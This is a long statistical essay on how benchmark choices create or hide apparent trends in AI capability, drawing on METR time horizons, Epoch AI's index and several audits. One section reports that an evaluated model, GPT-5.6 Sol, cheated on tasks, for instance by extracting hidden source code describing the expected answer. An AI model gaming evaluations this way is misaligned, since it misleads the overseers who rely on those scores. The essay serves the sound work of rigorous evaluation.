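Scores can change even when the tasks and the models' answers stay the same. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the estimated horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so progress looked somewhat faster than it should have. METR's correction cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

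The correction makes little difference to the worked series. Lowering all five 2025 horizons by the full 20% would lengthen the doubling time from 153 to 161 days and leave every rank unchanged.

Other choices in the same analysis have larger effects on the newest models. When METR changed every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original estimate was higher because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the logistic curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. No tasks are longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on long tasks to correct this. Reasonable alternatives to METR's success curve lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Most of the resulting estimates remain within the published intervals, but nearly all the changes go in the same direction, so they can't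 be treated as independent noise.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The rules for scoring an attempt are also part of the test. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

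| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not given |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of at least 24, or about 20 months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. The interval for the standard rule ends at 40 hours, below the results for both alternatives, so it does not cover this uncertainty. Discarding the attempts is not a neutral choice, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this strong.

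In a rank test, the scoring rule would determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol continues the trend or breaks it. Under the rule that gives it a horizon of 11.3 hours, it falls just below Claude Opus 4.6, which came out earlier and has a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, so the pair is an inversion. Under either of the other rules, GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead. How often a model cheats may also depend on the prompts and task wording, so an evaluator could also change the score unintentionally through these choices.

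METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. Using the trend this way is reasonable for judging risk, but an analyst who uses it to choose among the three figures cannot then count the chosen figure as new evidence for the trend.

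## Many evaluation runs but few model generations

Better grading and repeated runs make each model's score more accurate, but they do not add points to the series. A thousand runs on each of three models can show that the three differ. But the scores of three unrelated models would still be in rising order one time in six, however many times each is run.

### What counts as one observation

Pseudoreplication is the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one thing as if they were independent. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named it in 1984. In an example from *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, a researcher who takes blood from a rat in the morning and again in the afternoon has two samples but only one rat. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed experiments that treated parent animals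 and measured their offspring, and found pseudoreplication in 46% of the studies. Only 22% had clearly replicated the correct unit.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a single run with a million correlated measurements as "one experimental unit, observed a million times". It advises researchers to count units at the level where the experimental conditions vary independently.

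The unit to count depends on the question. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. Because the comparison is between two fixed models, each test item is a genuine replicate, and with enough items the test can detect a loss of 0.3 percentage points. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in language models, counts prompts instead of individual answers, which reduces one measurement from 670 rows to 52 units. For a claim about successive model generations, the unit is the generation, so the worked series has only six data points even though METR ran each model about a thousand times.

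### Noise from runs, tasks and models

Three kinds of noise separate a model's score from the underlying trend. The model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The evaluator may have picked tasks that are unusually easy or hard for it. And the model itself may be better or worse than the trend would predict, for instance because a training method worked unusually well. If these are independent, the variance of one score around the trend is

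Var = σ²(model) + [σ²(task) + σ²(run)/R]/N

where N is the number of tasks and R is the number of runs per task. More runs shrink only the last term. More tasks shrink everything in the brackets, and neither affects the first term.

If a model passes half of 100 tasks, with one run each, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. If the model always passes the same 50 tasks and always fails the others, rerunning them leaves the standard error at 5 points. If it passes some tasks on some runs and fails them on others, part of the error comes from this variation, and averaging over more runs reduces that part.

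Run-to-run randomness usually accounts for a small part of the uncertainty in a model's score, at least on one coding benchmark. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most, which would reduce a 5-point standard error to 4.3 or 3.8 points. The models' answers had fairly little randomness in this setting, and reruns would help more where there is more.

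Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard.

Reruns are more useful for comparing two models on the same tasks, because task difficulty affects both and partly cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems. Comparing two models' overall scores can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. However, these reruns still measure only the difference between two particular models.

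The table shows how each kind of extra data affects the estimated slope if models scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 7 points and the 5-point error is split as it is for the median model in the coding study.

| Design | Noise in one model's score (points) | Standard error of the slope (points per generation) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 generations, 100 tasks, 1 run each | 8.6 | 6.1 |
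| 3 generations, 100 tasks, 100 runs each | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| 3 generations, 400 tasks, 1 run each | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 6 generations, 100 tasks, 1 run each | 8.6 | 2.1 |

Doing a hundred times as many evaluation runs reduces the standard error of the slope by about 4%, while adding three more model generations reduces it by two thirds, because they add data points and lengthen the period the series covers.

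Extra data can make an analysis more misleading if the error calculation leaves out a source of noise. Many evaluations use one language model to grade another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that the usual standard errors omit variation from the choice of grader and the wording of its prompt. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. With human votes on chatbot answers, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that was slightly off.

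### The Jonckheere–Terpstra test

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test extends the Mann–Kendall test to ordered groups. It scores every run of a model against every run of each later model, as the Mann–Kendall test does for single measurements, but does not compare runs of the same model. With one run per model, the two tests are the same.

The test's null hypothesis is that all the runs come from the same distribution. Suppose there are three models, and the worst run of each later model beats the best run of the one before. Only one arrangement of the runs among the models gives an upward trend this strong, so the one-sided p-value is one divided by the number of possible arrangements.

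| Runs per model | Possible arrangements | One-sided p | Chance that three unrelated models rise in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.011 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1,680 | 0.0006 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 756,756 | 0.000001 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 5.6 trillion | 0.0000000000002 | 0.17 |

The tiny p-values are correct for testing whether these three models differ, but they are not evidence that the next generation will score higher too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists as a threat to validity that a finding about one model version may not hold for later ones.

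The test can report a rise even when the models are out of order. Take 12 runs per model, again with no overlap, and suppose that the first model scores lowest, the second highest and the third in between. Two pairs of models rise and one falls, and each pair of models contributes 144 comparisons, so S is 144. Without ties the variance is

Var(S) = [N²(2N + 3) − Σt²(2t + 3)]/18

where N is now the total number of runs and t is the number for each model. This gives 4,752, a standardised value of 2.07 and a two-sided p-value of 0.038. All six possible orders of the three models are significant at the 5% level, three as rises and three as falls. An analyst who used the test to look for a trend across generations would therefore find one every time.

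The simplest remedy is to average each model's runs and use one number per model in the trend test, but with three generations the one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/6.

### Pooling separate model lines

When one line of models is too short to show a trend, other lines can supply more evidence. The analyst counts inversions within each line and adds up the counts. The analyst never compares a Qwen model with a Gemma model, so it does not matter if one line scores higher overall.

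Each line of three model generations has three pairs and six possible orders. Four lines therefore have 12 pairs and 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations of orders, all equally likely if the lines are independent and there is no trend.

| Inversions among 12 pairs | Combinations with that many or fewer | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0015 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 41 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
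| 3 | 125 | 0.096 | 0.19 |

A single model line with three generations cannot show a significant trend at the 5% level, but four such lines combined can. The combined result is still significant with up to two inversions (pairs of generations within a line whose scores run against the trend) in total in a one-sided test, or one in a two-sided test.

Page's test does the same job with Spearman's correlation in place of Kendall's. It ranks the generations within each line, adds up the ranks for each generation, multiplies each total by the generation's number and sums the products:

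L = 1 × X₁ + 2 × X₂ + 3 × X₃

Here X₁ is the sum of the first generation's ranks across the lines, and so on. Four lines in perfect order give an L of 56. If two of those lines each have one neighbouring pair swapped, L is 54 and the one-sided p-value is 33/1,296, or 0.025. The summed Kendall statistic gives 0.032 because it counts two inversions in one line the same as one inversion in each of two lines, while Page's L falls further in the first case.

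Both p-values depend on the lines being independent, which is doubtful for language models. Developers train on much of the same text, copy each other's methods and sometimes train one model on another's outputs (distillation). Wang suggests that similar data and methods may explain why noise levels are so uniform across pairs of models. If the four lines were two pairs of near copies, the chance of four perfect orders would be 1/36 instead of 1/1,296. If all four moved together, it would be 1/6, as for a single line.

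Errors from shared tasks can also make the lines move together, as can test questions that leak into every developer's training data. Even real improvements may have a single source. If every developer adopts the same fine-tuning method in the same year, all four lines will improve, but this is evidence that one method works, not evidence of four separate trends. Lines from developers with different data and methods therefore provide more evidence than extra lines from the same few laboratories.

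### The audit of four release lines

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) audited three generations each of the open-source model lines Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They gave each model 200 questions from each of five benchmarks for truthfulness, social bias and safety, asking each question with three prompt templates. That makes 180 evaluations and about 36,000 answers, but only 12 models from four lines.

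The main question was how much scores change between neighbouring generations, in either direction. For each line, benchmark and template, the null model assumes that all three generations have the same true success rate, estimated by pooling their answers. It treats every evaluation as independent, draws new scores from binomial distributions with that rate, and averages the absolute changes. Over 5,000 repetitions, the average change was 2.22 percentage points. The observed average was 8.00 points, 3.60 times as large.

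Fan and colleagues present this ratio as an effect size, not a p-value, because the models answered the same questions and the three templates give correlated results. The correlation between templates does not affect the conclusion much. If it were perfect, the average change under the null model would rise by a factor of about √3, to 3.8 points, which is less than half the observed change. The result supports their advice to retest each new release instead of carrying an old score forward.

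Large changes do not amount to a trend, however. A line that gained 8 points and then lost them again would show the same average absolute change as one that gained 8 points twice. In the audit, 19 of the 40 changes between neighbouring generations were declines. Counting inversions in the published scores gives a separate test of direction for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Inversions among 12 pairs | One-sided p for a rise |
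|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social bias in answers | 2 | 0.032 |
| ToxiGen | Recognising toxic text | 4 | 0.22 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotypes | 6 | 0.60 |
| XSTest | Refusing only unsafe requests | 6 | 0.60 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 8 | 0.90 |

Only the BBQ scores appear to rise, and the evidence for that is fragile. With five independent benchmarks and no trend in any of them, at least one would show evidence this strong about 15% of the time. The second and third Yi models also came out in the same month, as smaller and larger versions of Yi-1.5. If they are treated as tied in time, the p-value becomes 66/1,296, or 0.051. Gemma's largest gain on BBQ, from 30.3% to 65.0%, came with a move from 9 billion to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so model size may explain part of it.

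Whether TruthfulQA scores show a clear decline across generations depends on the unit of analysis. Fan and colleagues report an average change of −3.1 points per generation, with a 95% interval of −4.5 to −1.7, but they label this analysis exploratory and warn that their intervals are probably too narrow. The interval reflects noise in the answers of these 12 models. The average changes per generation were +4.5 points for Yi, −8.9 for Qwen, −0.4 for Mistral and −7.6 for Gemma. Treating these four model lines as the units gives an interval of −13 to +7, so a general trend could go in either direction.

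The audit covers models of up to 12 billion parameters and uses non-standard versions of four of the five benchmarks, so its numbers may not apply to large commercial models.

### Eight multimodal models in two generations

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* by Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) covers commercial multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. It has far more data per model and fewer generations. Ford and her co-authors sent the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their successors, and collected 82,256 human ratings of how harmful the responses were. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced harmful content.

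| Line | Earlier model | Later model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 0.19 → 0.27 |
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09 → 0.19 |
| Pixtral | Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 0.62 → 0.55 |
| Qwen | Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 0.39 → 0.34 |

Two model lines became easier to attack and two became harder. With two generations per line, each line provides only one comparison, and even if all four had changed in the same direction, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.125. The study therefore could not have established a general trend. Ford and colleagues make the narrower claim that safety does not improve steadily with every update, which a single reliable decline is enough to support.

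The small number of raters also limits comparisons between model generations. Seventeen people rated the earlier models and 12 rated the later ones. Apparently nobody rated both, since one of the analyses has 29 raters in total. In the study's statistical model, most comparisons between models of the same generation have a standard error of about 0.06, while comparisons across generations have one of about 0.24. The cross-generation error is larger because different people rated each generation and some rate more severely than others. Rater severity has a standard deviation of 0.60, which would alone give a standard error of 0.60 × √(1/17 + 1/12) = 0.23. Thousands more ratings from the same people would hardly reduce this error, but it would fall if a few people rated both generations.

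Harsher raters in the second phase would have made all four lines look worse, so harsher rating alone cannot explain why two lines rose and two fell. The directions are still uncertain for other reasons. The table uses figures from the paper's appendix, but the main text gives different rates for the earlier models, and with those rates Qwen's improvement disappears. GPT's direction also depends on the threshold for harm. The share of its responses rated at least mildly harmful rose from 19% to 27%, but the share rated very or extremely harmful fell from 9.4% to 5.5%.

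### What a hierarchical model adds

A hierarchical model jointly estimates the variation between runs, tasks, generations and lines. It can use every run without treating them all as independent evidence for a trend. It also moves each line's estimated trend towards the average of all the lines, adjusting the noisiest estimates most. Analysts therefore don't have to choose between analysing the four lines separately and assuming that they all behave alike.

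An analyst can also use such a model to answer questions at more than one level. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* that researchers may avoid the correct methods because their hypothesis is about the repeated measurements and not the genuine replicates. An AI evaluator may likewise want to know both how these 12 models differ and what a new line would do.

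The answer for a new line depends on how much trends vary between lines, and four lines contain little information about that. In a Bayesian analysis the researcher supplies a prior, a probability distribution that states which values are plausible before seeing the data. The TruthfulQA results show how much this choice matters. The four average changes have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, but if they are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 4 to 23. Fixing it at different values gives very different intervals for the average trend:

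| Assumed standard deviation between lines (points) | 95% interval for the average change per generation (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 to −1.7 |
| 6 | −9.1 to 3.0 |
| 12 | −14.9 to 8.8 |

The interval in the first row is almost the same as the one calculated by ignoring differences between lines. A prior that concentrates the size of these differences near zero would therefore repeat the original error in a more sophisticated model. An analyst with only a few lines should state this prior and show the result under at least one wider alternative.

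## How the choice of models and start dates creates or removes a trend

Analysts choose which models to include in a series and where it begins, often after seeing the scores. Either choice can make noise look like a trend or hide a real one. For example, the worked series omits the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which has a horizon of 3.6 minutes in METR's January table. Adding it shortens the least-squares doubling time from 153 days to 138 and lowers the Mann–Kendall p-value from 0.017 to 0.003.

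### Records in pure noise

A frontier series keeps a model only if it beats every earlier one, so its values always rise. Suppose 83 models are equally capable and their scores differ only by luck. On average, five of them will set a record when released. An analyst who keeps only those five will see scores that rise every time, with a p-value of 0.017, even though the models have not improved.

Glick, in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (1978), derives how many records to expect from chance alone. The first value is always a record. The second beats it with probability 1/2, and the third is the highest of three with probability 1/3. If every ordering is equally likely, value number i is the highest so far with probability 1/i, so the expected number of records R among n values is

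E(R) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

Whether one value sets a record is independent of whether any other does, so the variances also add up:

Var(R) = Σ(1/i − 1/i²), with i running from 1 to n

| Unrelated values | Average number of records | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 26 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 65 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 179 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 2.4 |

The average number of records grows slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of values, n. Doubling n adds about 0.7 records on average, and half the time it adds none.

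Glick checked the formula against 65 years of rainfall in Vancouver, treating each calendar month as a separate series. Record highs and lows, counted forwards and backwards in time, averaged 4.77 per series, compared with 4.76 from the formula. People Glick asked usually guessed more than five.

### The Foster–Stuart test

In 1954 F. G. Foster and A. Stuart used these probabilities to build a trend test. It needs the whole series, including the values that set no record. The analyst counts the record highs and record lows after the first value and takes the difference:

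D = highs − lows

Without a trend, each later value is as likely to be a new low as a new high, so D averages zero. Its variance is

Var(D) = 2(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

A rising series has many record highs and few record lows, which makes D large. According to Glick, Foster and Stuart compared annual rainfall at Oxford with results from British athletics championships. Records were much more common in athletics, where training and recruitment had improved.

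In the worked series, every model after GPT-4 except Claude Opus 4 sets a new high, and none sets a new low, so D is 4. Of the 720 possible orderings, 11 give a D at least that high, so the two-sided p-value is 22/720, or 0.031. The Mann–Kendall test gives 0.017 because it also uses comparisons with models that were neither the best nor the worst so far. The documentation for *foster.test*, a function in the R package RecordTest, cites later versions of the test by Diersen and Trenkler that weight the records or split the series. Weighting makes sense because a late record is less likely to occur by chance than an early one.

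The test fails if someone has already removed the models that set no record. METR classes 11 of the 14 models on its current suite as state of the art, whereas 14 unrelated values would average 3.3 records. But METR left out some older models because they had been far from the frontier, so the count is high partly because of which models it included. METR also warns readers not to treat its tracker as a complete list of the most capable models. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published time horizon when METR last updated the page in May.

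### The records in Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's capability index is much better suited to the test, because its list of models includes weak ones as well as strong ones. The version Epoch AI used in September 2026 has 230 models released between February 2023 and August 2026. Several models often came out on the same day, so the simplest method is to compare each day's best score with all earlier scores.

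On this count, 19 release days had a new high score, including the first. If scores were unrelated to release date, we would expect about five such days, and fewer than one random ordering in 100,000 would produce 19. After the first day there were 18 highs and only two lows, so D, the number of highs minus the number of lows, is 16, which is at least five standard deviations above zero. The two lows came in March and April 2023, and no later model scored below them, even though developers continued to release small models.

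The timing of the records is also hard to explain by chance. The list contained 112 models by the end of 2024. If scores were unrelated to time, we would expect the 118 later models to set 0.7 records, but they set 11.

Some of these records may be measurement error. Claude 3 Opus, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each beat the previous best by less than one point, while their 90% intervals are about 4 to 7 points wide. Removing those four leaves 15 records. A more serious problem is that the scores are not independent, since one developer often releases several related models. The list also begins with many small open models, which made early records easier to set. Neither problem seems large enough to account for 11 records in 2025 and 2026.

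Epoch AI's published trend lines use models it labels as state of the art within their own class, either reasoning or conventional. Five of the ten models on the conventional line came out after o1-mini, a reasoning model, and scored below the best reasoning model then available. These five belong in a comparison of the two classes, but a series of the best available systems would exclude them.

### What a frontier series is good for

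A government worried about dangerous capabilities needs to know what the best available system can do. Weaker models released in the same month have little bearing on that, and including them could be misleading, because the average score could fall while the best score continued to rise if developers released more small, cheap models. Records are also the natural thing to study in some other fields. *Comment on the paper* (van Dantzig and Hemelrijk, 1954), a response to Foster and Stuart's paper, gives the example of research on floods.

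A frontier series is therefore a reasonable basis for estimating how fast the best systems improve, as long as the evidence for a trend comes from elsewhere. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind Epoch AI's index and fitted it to 179 models. Using only the models that were state of the art when released, it estimated a gain of 0.55 capability units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In the worked series, keeping only record-setting models invalidates the rank test but barely affects the slope. This selection removes Claude Opus 4 and changes the least-squares doubling time from 153 days to 151.

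The slope is less reliable when measurement error is large compared with the gains. A model with a lucky score is more likely to set a record, so record scores tend to be too high. This bias grows with the number of models tested. If equally capable models have independent normal errors, the best score is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true value with two models and 1.54 above it with ten. An evaluator who went from testing two models a year to testing ten would see the best score rise by almost one standard deviation without any real progress.

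The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, compared with 1.7-fold in an earlier Anthropic document. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes the difference to using data from models that Anthropic had not yet released. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate, could explain the data from public models alone, but that the data from unreleased models rule this out.

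### How the start date changes the result

Starting the worked series at successively later models gives the following results.

| First model | Models left | Least squares (days) | Theil–Sen (days) | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 | 153 | 148 | 0.017 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 118 | 114 | 0.083 |
| o3 | 4 | 136 | 147 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 115 | 112 | 0.33 |

Leaving out GPT-4 makes growth look faster, but the trend is no longer significant. An analyst could therefore use the same data to claim either rapid progress or no significant progress. The o3 row shows that a later start does not always give faster growth. o3's score was high for its date, and starting a line at a high point makes it flatter.

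METR's own estimates become faster with each later start date.

| Models released since | Doubling time, older suite (days) | Doubling time, current suite (days) | Growth per year, current suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17-fold |

The 196.5-day figure combines both suites. All these estimates predate the correction of March 2026, which would probably lengthen them somewhat.

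The models released since 2024 appear in all three calculations, so the three start dates do not provide independent evidence of faster growth. The pattern could mean that progress sped up, but a few unusually strong recent models would also produce it. The 2024 estimate has no uncertainty interval, although it needs one the most.

Epoch AI's line for conventional models is even more sensitive to where it starts. It starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and rises by 6.4 points a year. It would rise by 9.8 points a year if it started 18 days earlier, with Meta's LLaMA-65B, and by 10.8 if it started with Claude 3 Opus, the next record after GPT-4. Starting with GPT-4 gives a lower slope because GPT-4 scored almost as high as Claude 3 Opus, released nearly a year later, so the data begin with a long flat stretch.

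Reasoning models' scores rise by 14 points a year, which is 2.2 times the rate for conventional models if the conventional line starts with GPT-4, but only 1.3 times if it starts with Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI's choice to start with GPT-4 is defensible, since it judges GPT-4 to be the first frontier model in the standard data. But the two fitted lines are not enough to support a ratio that changes this much when one model is removed. The same concern applies to METR's comparison at Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

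A free choice of start date also raises the rate of false alarms. Suppose an analyst runs the two-sided Mann–Kendall test on six values with no trend, and then on the last five if the first result is not significant. The chance of finding a significant trend rises from 1.7% to 2.8%. The increase is small because the result for five values is significant only if they rise at every step or fall at every step. A longer series offers more possible start dates and so more chances for a false alarm.

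### Justifying a start date in advance

The best reason for a start date is one that doesn't depend on the scores. METR's 2023 start is a good example. The current suite has no results for earlier models, so starting in 2023 keeps the series on one suite.

A documented change in technology can also justify a start date. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and anyone can verify that without looking at a capability index. But analysts consider this event important partly because scores jumped soon afterwards, so the date isn't fully independent of the data.

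A third option is to take a date suggested by old data and test it on new models. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported a doubling time of 207 days since 2019 but 143 days for models from 2024. It also found o3 significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006) and suggested that growth might have been faster since 2024. Later models can test this suggestion, but the worked series has too few of them. Even counting o3, there are only four, and they give a doubling time of 136 days with a 95% interval from no growth to a doubling every 67 days.

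If no start date has a strong justification, it is better to report trends from several. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, fits trends to METR's horizons from both 2019 and 2023. It also fits a line only to frontier models released before its proposed turning point for coding agents, then compares the predictions with later models. This tests the earlier trend against data that were not used to fit it, although the study acknowledges that the test cannot validate the future path.

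The same study follows METR's rule of leaving out models with a measured horizon above 16 hours. The rule excludes unreliable numbers, but it also selects models by their scores, which tends to make the end of the trend too flat. For example, if two models have a true horizon of 15 hours and one is measured at 18 by luck, only the other stays in the series. Recording models measured above the limit as "more than 16 hours" avoids this bias.

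### Testing many series at once

An analyst who tests many series will find some trends by chance. Suppose that incident reports fall into 24 categories and none has a real trend. Testing each at the 5% level gives up to 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false trends on average. If the categories are independent, the chance of at least one false trend is up to 71%.

These figures are upper limits because the Mann–Kendall test's false-alarm rate is only 1.7% with six annual totals. At that rate, 24 tests produce 0.4 false trends on average, and at least one about a third of the time. A report that mentions only the category with the clearest rise can still easily mislead readers.

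The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 24 categories, a trend counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/24, or about 0.0021. This keeps the chance of finding one or more false trends at or below 5%, even if the categories are related. The table shows how many inversions a series can have and still meet this threshold.

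| Annual totals | Most inversions, one test | Most inversions, 24 tests with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | cannot pass |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 5 |
| 13 | 22 | 14 |

With six years of data, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0028, so no category can pass after the correction, even if its count multiplies every year. A category could pass with a seventh year of data, but only if its count rose every year.

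The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to keep the average share of false results among the reported trends below 5%, instead of preventing any false result. The analyst sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × 0.05/24

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th lowest p-value. The k categories with the lowest p-values then count as significant. With six annual totals, one category in perfect order still fails, but two such categories both pass, because 0.0028 is below 2 × 0.05/24 = 0.0042. Categories with one inversion can pass only if at least eight have no more than one. The usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way. Incident categories that depend on the same news coverage may well meet that condition, but a surge in coverage could still make many of them rise together.

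The analyst can mostly avoid this problem by running fewer tests. A single test on the total, or on inversions summed across all categories, needs no correction for multiple testing if the analyst chose it beforehand. It cannot show which category is rising, but six annual totals per category would rarely be enough to show that anyway.

Readers cannot easily correct for choices that a paper doesn't report. Three start dates, two task suites and two success rates give 12 possible doubling times from METR's data alone. These estimates share most of their models and tasks, so a correction that treats them as 12 independent tests would be too strict. A table of all 12 would show how much the published figure depends on these choices.

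## Testing whether AI progress has sped up

METR's doubling time gets shorter with each later start date. This suggests that progress has sped up, but it does not test the idea. A test needs a line that can bend, and the usual choice is a two-piece linear fit, or broken line, whose straight pieces meet at a breakpoint:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the capability score, t is the date and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it. The slope ratio, (b + c)/b, is 1 if the speed has not changed and 2 if it has doubled. For time horizons, y should again be the logarithm of the horizon, because fitting a broken line to minutes would make steady doubling look like an acceleration.

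With a breakpoint at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the worked series has a doubling time of 165 days before and 118 days after, a slope ratio of 1.4 (95% interval 0.6 to 2.7). The p-value for a change in slope is 0.26. The six models show a significant upward trend, but they fall far short of showing that its speed has changed. GPT-4 is the only model before the breakpoint, so an error in its horizon directly affects the first slope. The ratio is 1.8 with GPT-4's horizon at the top of METR's interval and 1.1 with it at the bottom.

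### Searching for the breakpoint

The p-value of 0.26 is valid only if the analyst chose the breakpoint before seeing the scores. More often, the analyst tries every date and keeps the one that fits best. Noise nearly always makes a straight series look bent somewhere, and the ordinary p-value is not adjusted for the dates the analyst tried and dropped.

Neighbouring breakpoints give similar results, so the search does less damage than the same number of independent tests. The statistician Robert Davies derived an upper limit on the false-alarm rate for problems of this kind. For a two-piece line fitted to a long, evenly spaced series with independent normal errors, it works out as

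P(false alarm) ≤ 2[Φ(−u) + (L/2π)e^(−u²/2)], with L = √3 ln((1 − s)/s)

where u is the cutoff for the standardised change in slope, normally 1.96, and s is the share of the series at each end in which the analyst does not look for a break. If the search covers the middle 70% of the series, the false-alarm rate can rise from 5% to 19%. If it covers the middle 90%, the limit is 29%. To keep the rate at 5%, the best breakpoint would need an ordinary p-value of about 0.011 in the first case and 0.007 in the second.

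The problem is worse for short series than these figures indicate. A late breakpoint may leave only one or two models from which to estimate the second slope, and people care most about recent breakpoints.

### How well a broken line detects a speed-up

Ho and colleagues tested this kind of detector on artificial data. In a typical setup, 600 models came out over ten years, and each was tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. True capability rose by about 0.55 units a year until a chosen date, then two, four or eight times as fast. They estimated capabilities from the benchmark scores alone, then fitted a two-piece line to the record-setting models, estimating the breakpoint from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold.

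At the baseline noise level, the detector found a doubling of speed within two to three months if every model accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

On series with no acceleration, the detector raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. This makes its fast detection less impressive, since a detector that raises false alarms so easily will often raise an alarm soon after a real change by luck. It may also partly explain why the detector did not find an eightfold acceleration much sooner than a doubling. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend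 it only for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

Suppose that an analyst gives a doubling of speed a 10% chance before looking at the data, and that the detector finds a real doubling 90% of the time (an assumed figure). The probability after an alarm is then

(0.10 × 0.90)/(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 0.21

| False-alarm rate | Belief after an alarm, starting from 10% | Belief after an alarm, starting from 50% |
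|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 95% |
| 14% | 42% | 87% |
| 38% | 21% | 70% |
| 54% | 16% | 63% |

An alarm from this detector should roughly double a low initial probability that AI progress has sped up. The absence of an alarm is more informative. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, it would cut a 10% probability to about 2%.

The artificial data also had many more models per year than most real series. They included 60 a year, or about 15 every three months, whereas a single developer may release one or two record-setting models in that time.
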